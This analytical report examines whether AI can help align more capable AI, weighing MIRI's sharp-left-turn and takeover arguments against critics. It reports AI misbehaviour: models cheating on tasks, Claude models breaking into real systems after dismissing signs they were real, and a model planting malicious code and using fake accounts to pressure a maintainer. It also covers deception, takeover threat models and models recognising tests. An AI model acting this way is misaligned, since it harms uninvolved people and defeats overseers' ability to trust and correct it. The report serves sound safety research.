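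The 2025 book closes this gap by applying the argument to alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI able to solve the problem would be "too smart, too dangerous" to trust, and they expect a human-level AI to fail just as people have. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) adds that Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI could help with interpretability but say that seeing a problem is different from being able to fix it. In their online material, the two also claim that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right.

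*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a direct reply to the book, denies that the work needs AI beyond human genius. Developers could start with an AI they trust on research tasks that take an expert 12 months. They would ask it to build one they can trust on 24-month tasks, and so on, with each AI aligning a successor only slightly more capable than itself. The weaker AI could still grade the stronger one. For example, it might have access to the outcomes of past events that the stronger one has to forecast, or many copies of it could check a single answer.

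Seven such doublings lead from tasks that would take a person one year to tasks that would take 128 years. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving trust, the whole chain has a 93% chance. At 90% per step, the chain has a 48% chance. These figures assume the steps are independent, but a better-aligned AI might make the next step safer, and an undetected flaw might make every later step fail.

Critics in the comments said that the reply was circular because it required the first AI to be aligned already. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where automatic checks can catch it, and asked who would catch it in alignment research. The reply's author agreed that everything depends on the first AI in the chain, but saw no reason to be confident that training on year-long research tasks would produce an AI that schemes on similar tasks.

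This narrows the dispute to a question developers can partly test. A fast AI could finish many such projects while they watched, though checking whether the results are right would take much longer.

The claim that useful skills are also dangerous is partly correct. Yudkowsky's analogy is that no one can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. An AI that finds subtle bugs in training code can probably find security holes too. But Kraus notes that intelligence is not the same as power. To take over, an AI would also need access to computers, laboratories or weapons, and would have to overcome resistance from billions of people and perhaps billions of other AI systems. Better security can deny it that access without making it worse at research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the other AI systems might side with the attacker. Their reply is strongest when the AI and its guards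 are copies of the same model.

### Whether alignment has to come first

Carlsmith quotes a short version of this objection from *The Compendium* (Leahy, Alfour and colleagues, 2024), which says that using AI to align AI contains an "ordering error", because people need alignment before they can safely and effectively use AI. It argues that such plans assume alignment will be solved along the way without explaining how. *The Problem* also describes plans that use unaligned AI to align superintelligence as unsound. At least in early 2024, MIRI's leaders preferred to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the enhanced people.

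On the stricter of its two readings, the objection is that people must know how to align a superintelligence before any AI can usefully help. That is hard to defend after Anthropic's 2026 experiments, in which Claude agents reduced misbehaviour in other models even though the agents sometimes tried to cheat.

On the looser reading, an AI has to be aligned enough for people to trust it with the particular work they give it. That takes little alignment if the work can be scored reliably, but if nobody can check the work, people have to rely on the AI's honesty, which alignment research is supposed to establish. The objection is therefore stronger when a larger share of essential alignment work has no independent check.

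Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that the required standard is lower than MIRI assumes. Developers need an AI that follows instructions safely, and such an AI can have flaws without causing a disaster. Its long-term goals need not be ones that developers would be happy to see it pursue to the limit. This argument applies best to AI of intermediate ability, which people would have to align without much help.

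Anthropic has published a similar view, called "Bumpers", that trial and error could adequately align early AGI without any deep breakthrough. It acknowledges that developers would give up confident, principled arguments for safety, and that repeated use of the same tests would favour models that pass them for the wrong reasons. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objects that any such plan applies untried methods to a problem of unknown difficulty, where failure kills everyone. More tests on weaker models would reduce the first two concerns, but the third is a reason to demand far more confidence than companies usually want before they release a product.

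### What human evolution shows

The main example of a sharp left turn is the human species. Natural selection rewarded only leaving descendants, and it eventually produced general intelligence. Soares observes that with machines, humans far exceed every other animal in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Humans also invented contraception, which lets them avoid having descendants. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky stresses how late human behaviour stopped serving reproduction. By his rough dating, farming appeared 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and behaviour still served reproduction fairly well until a burst of technology at the end.

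Critics of the analogy explain this burst by culture. An animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it learns dies with it, so a species improves mainly through its genes. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes over a billion adjustments in the time evolution makes one. Once humans could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, knowledge could build up about 100,000 times faster than genes improve. AI developers have no comparable loss of learning to fix, and language models already learn from human culture. On this view, AI might still advance very fast by improving AI research, but evolution provides no evidence for a sudden leap in generality.

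Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training but thinks these critics leave something out. Human progress requires people to produce and share ideas, pick out the good ones and keep building on them. Language models share ideas very well. But when Byrnes wrote in January 2025, publicly available models could not permanently discard an idea they had found to be wrong. An AI that can do all of this could move far beyond existing human knowledge, as people today have moved far beyond what the ancient Egyptians knew.

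Byrnes expects this change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and fears that people will waste that time. Two years is well above Cotra's minimum of six months to a year. Even a careful defence of the sharp left turn can therefore be consistent with a research window, if AI is useful and safe during the transition.

The analogy's lesson about goals is also disputed. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that most people still want children, and specifically their own. Byrnes answers that most countries have birth rates below replacement level and that nobody bids their life savings to become a sperm donor.

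Byrnes replaces evolution with an imagined designer called Ev, who gives early humans drives such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, finds that they behave as she hoped, and leaves. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress the hunger she designed. Whether she would be pleased depends on what she wanted, but she would be surprised, because humans kept creating options that her tests never included. An AI that invents new technology would also create options that its tests never included.

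But developers can check on an AI every day, whereas Ev looked away for 100,000 years. Optimists also argue that preferences generalize further than abilities. A person who doesn't know how to make a plague can still object to one, so an AI could learn the objection before it learns the method. Byrnes accepts that supervision improves the outlook but doubts that people will keep up with the speed at which AI works.

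Yudkowsky gives a more general reason to expect alignment to fail. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but a bad goal causes no such failure as long as the AI behaves well in the situations people test. One objection is that if people can judge outcomes well, every training step teaches an AI both how to act and what to aim for, so ability and alignment should improve together. In a companion post, Soares replies that much of the gain in ability may come from outside training, just as most modern human knowledge is in books rather than genes. Developers could watch for this by measuring how much an AI improves through notes, tools and collaboration without further training.

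### When the first sharp turn comes

A sharp capability gain would not always eliminate the window for alignment research. A LessWrong post argues that the danger of such a gain depends on how capable AI is when alignment first fails badly. The table restates this argument using this report's two thresholds.

| Where alignment first fails badly | What researchers have at that point |
|---|---|
| Well below both thresholds | Models too weak to cause a catastrophe, so they can study the failure and try again |
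| Above the opening threshold but below the closing one | A lot of help from AI already, and countermeasures that still hold |
| Above the closing threshold, after AI has done a great deal of alignment research | Much better methods, but no protection if those methods fail |
| Above the closing threshold, before AI is much help | No useful AI help, no warning from weaker models and no second attempt |

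MIRI fears the outcome in the last row. It could happen with an AI that cannot yet do original research but can plan and carry out an attack with a known pathogen. The post suggests causing the first failure at a safer level, by putting weak models in situations that encourage them to misbehave and studying the results.

*AGI Ruin* gives three conditions for solving later alignment failures in advance by studying weak models. Researchers have to predict all of those failures, produce every one in weak models, and find remedies that still work in strong ones. Yudkowsky also gives a rough estimate of how many they might miss. If deliberate deception of developers appears about as early as the average alignment problem of superintelligence, around half of those problems appear only after it.

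Deception is already among the failures that Anthropic can measure and reduce, so by that estimate roughly half of the problems are still to come. The figure is a guess from ignorance, as Yudkowsky says, and a problem that appears later might still appear well before the threshold at which the window closes. The early failures do at least show that the safest row of the table is partly accurate. *The Problem* warns against taking too much comfort from them, because the first AI systems to try deception are bad at it, which leads some observers to conclude that the behaviour is harmless.

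### The case for gradual progress

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) assumes that future AI will largely be a scaled-up version of today's. If so, researchers can develop and test safety methods on current models and expect the lessons to carry over. The essay also concludes that methods that show no sign of working now will probably not work later. It argues that AI should do a growing share of safety research, but that an automated AI scientist probably won't deliver a complete solution.

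Kraus makes the related criticism that the 2025 book does not explain why there should be a clean break between AI weak enough to study and AI strong enough to kill everyone. Without such a break, people could keep using each generation to make the next one safer. Kraus also finds it implausible that, in the book's fictional takeover, developers do no real safety testing and no government has meaningful rules, since job losses, scams and other visible harms would probably have alarmed people long before.

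Another critic paired eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in capability and expected none of the 88 combinations to fail catastrophically. For example, a method for training a model on human feedback should still work after someone finds a more efficient way to train the model. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary progress, but none of those advances gave a model a real opportunity to take over.

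Yudkowsky and Soares base their reply on that opportunity. They compare early safety tests to testing a spacecraft only on Earth before sending it to Mars. *The Problem* argues that you can't learn how a candidate for high office would use real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. An AI could improve by tiny steps and still behave well until it expected an attack to succeed.

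This reply defeats the simplest argument from gradual progress, since a smooth rise in ability can produce an abrupt change in behaviour. But there could still be warning, because the threshold at which the window closes is gradual, and AI systems may differ in patience and in how well they judge their chances. People would probably see failed attempts before a successful one if some systems would gamble on a 5% chance of success, but would see none if all of them would wait for near-certainty. Takeoff speed still matters if there are failed attempts, because they help only if people have time to respond.

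### What happened in 2026

The 2026 results in mathematics are a problem for the claim that there is no safe level of capability. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

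The Riemann hypothesis also appears in the 2025 book, where, as Kraus recounts, the fictional AI can solve it when its training ends, then steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and conquers the world. Real AI has done the mathematics without being able to do the rest. AI also does a large and growing share of AI research at the leading companies, yet METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models to be low. So an AI can be extremely useful for some research and still be far from able to take over.

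Progress in mathematics does not yet show that AI can be extremely useful for alignment research. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and the community that maintains the checking software certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. No program can certify that a model will refuse a real chance to seize power. Progress in mathematics may therefore be as poor a predictor of progress on the hardest alignment work as AlphaGo Zero's progress in Go was of progress in science. Someone who believes the no-safe-level claim can consistently say that AI has not yet reached the threshold at which the window opens.

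The year's security incidents are evidence for MIRI's side. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told that everything was simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. When they saw signs that the systems were real, they discounted them and carried on. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it.

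A July test by the UK government's AI Security Institute produced a more worrying result. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* reports that Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In replays, telling the model that the target was a real, uninvolved person did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. This fits Soares's warning that good answers to moral questions are poor evidence of alignment.

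The incidents also show how hacking could be the skill that first brings AI to the threshold where the research window closes. But the failures happened at a capability level where people could detect and replay them and study their causes. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising tests.

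The events of 2026 make the broad no-safe-level claim less likely, since there has turned out to be a gap between very useful AI and AI capable of takeover. They are much weaker evidence against a narrower version of the claim, which covers only alignment work that nobody can check. They are also modest evidence against the too-fast claim, because progress has accelerated over many months and several models. They give some support to MIRI's view on whether alignment carries over to new situations, since safety training did not stop the models from attacking real systems.

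### What would count for or against each claim

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| No safe level exists | Models defeat the best available countermeasures in tests while their help with hard-to-check alignment research is still small | A model that cannot defeat those countermeasures makes such research several times as fast, and later work confirms the results |
| AI passes the safe level too fast | One new model jumps most of the distance between the thresholds, or each similar step takes far less time than the last | Several successive models fall between the thresholds, with months to study each |
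| Alignment does not carry over | Methods that worked on one generation suddenly fail on the next, especially when it gains new options | The same methods keep working through several large gains in ability, including in situations the models take to be real |

Companies can start on the first row now, by testing one model both as an attacker and as an alignment researcher. Attack tests should use countermeasures people could have in place by the time such models are common, since today's may be unnecessarily weak. A model might hold back during the tests, so researchers would need ways to make it show its full ability.

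Soares says his mind could be changed by a better technical understanding of intelligence, or by AI that passes certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He could not specify those levels in advance. He also expects little further warning, so he admits that people who doubt his view now will probably doubt it until it is too late. This makes the claim hard to test, though not necessarily false.

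Even the best results in the third row would not show how an AI behaves once it has a real chance of taking over. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by convincing weaker models that such a chance is real, or by learning to read an AI's goals from its internal activity. A longer window gives them more time for both, but they still cannot observe how an AI handles a real chance before the first one arises.
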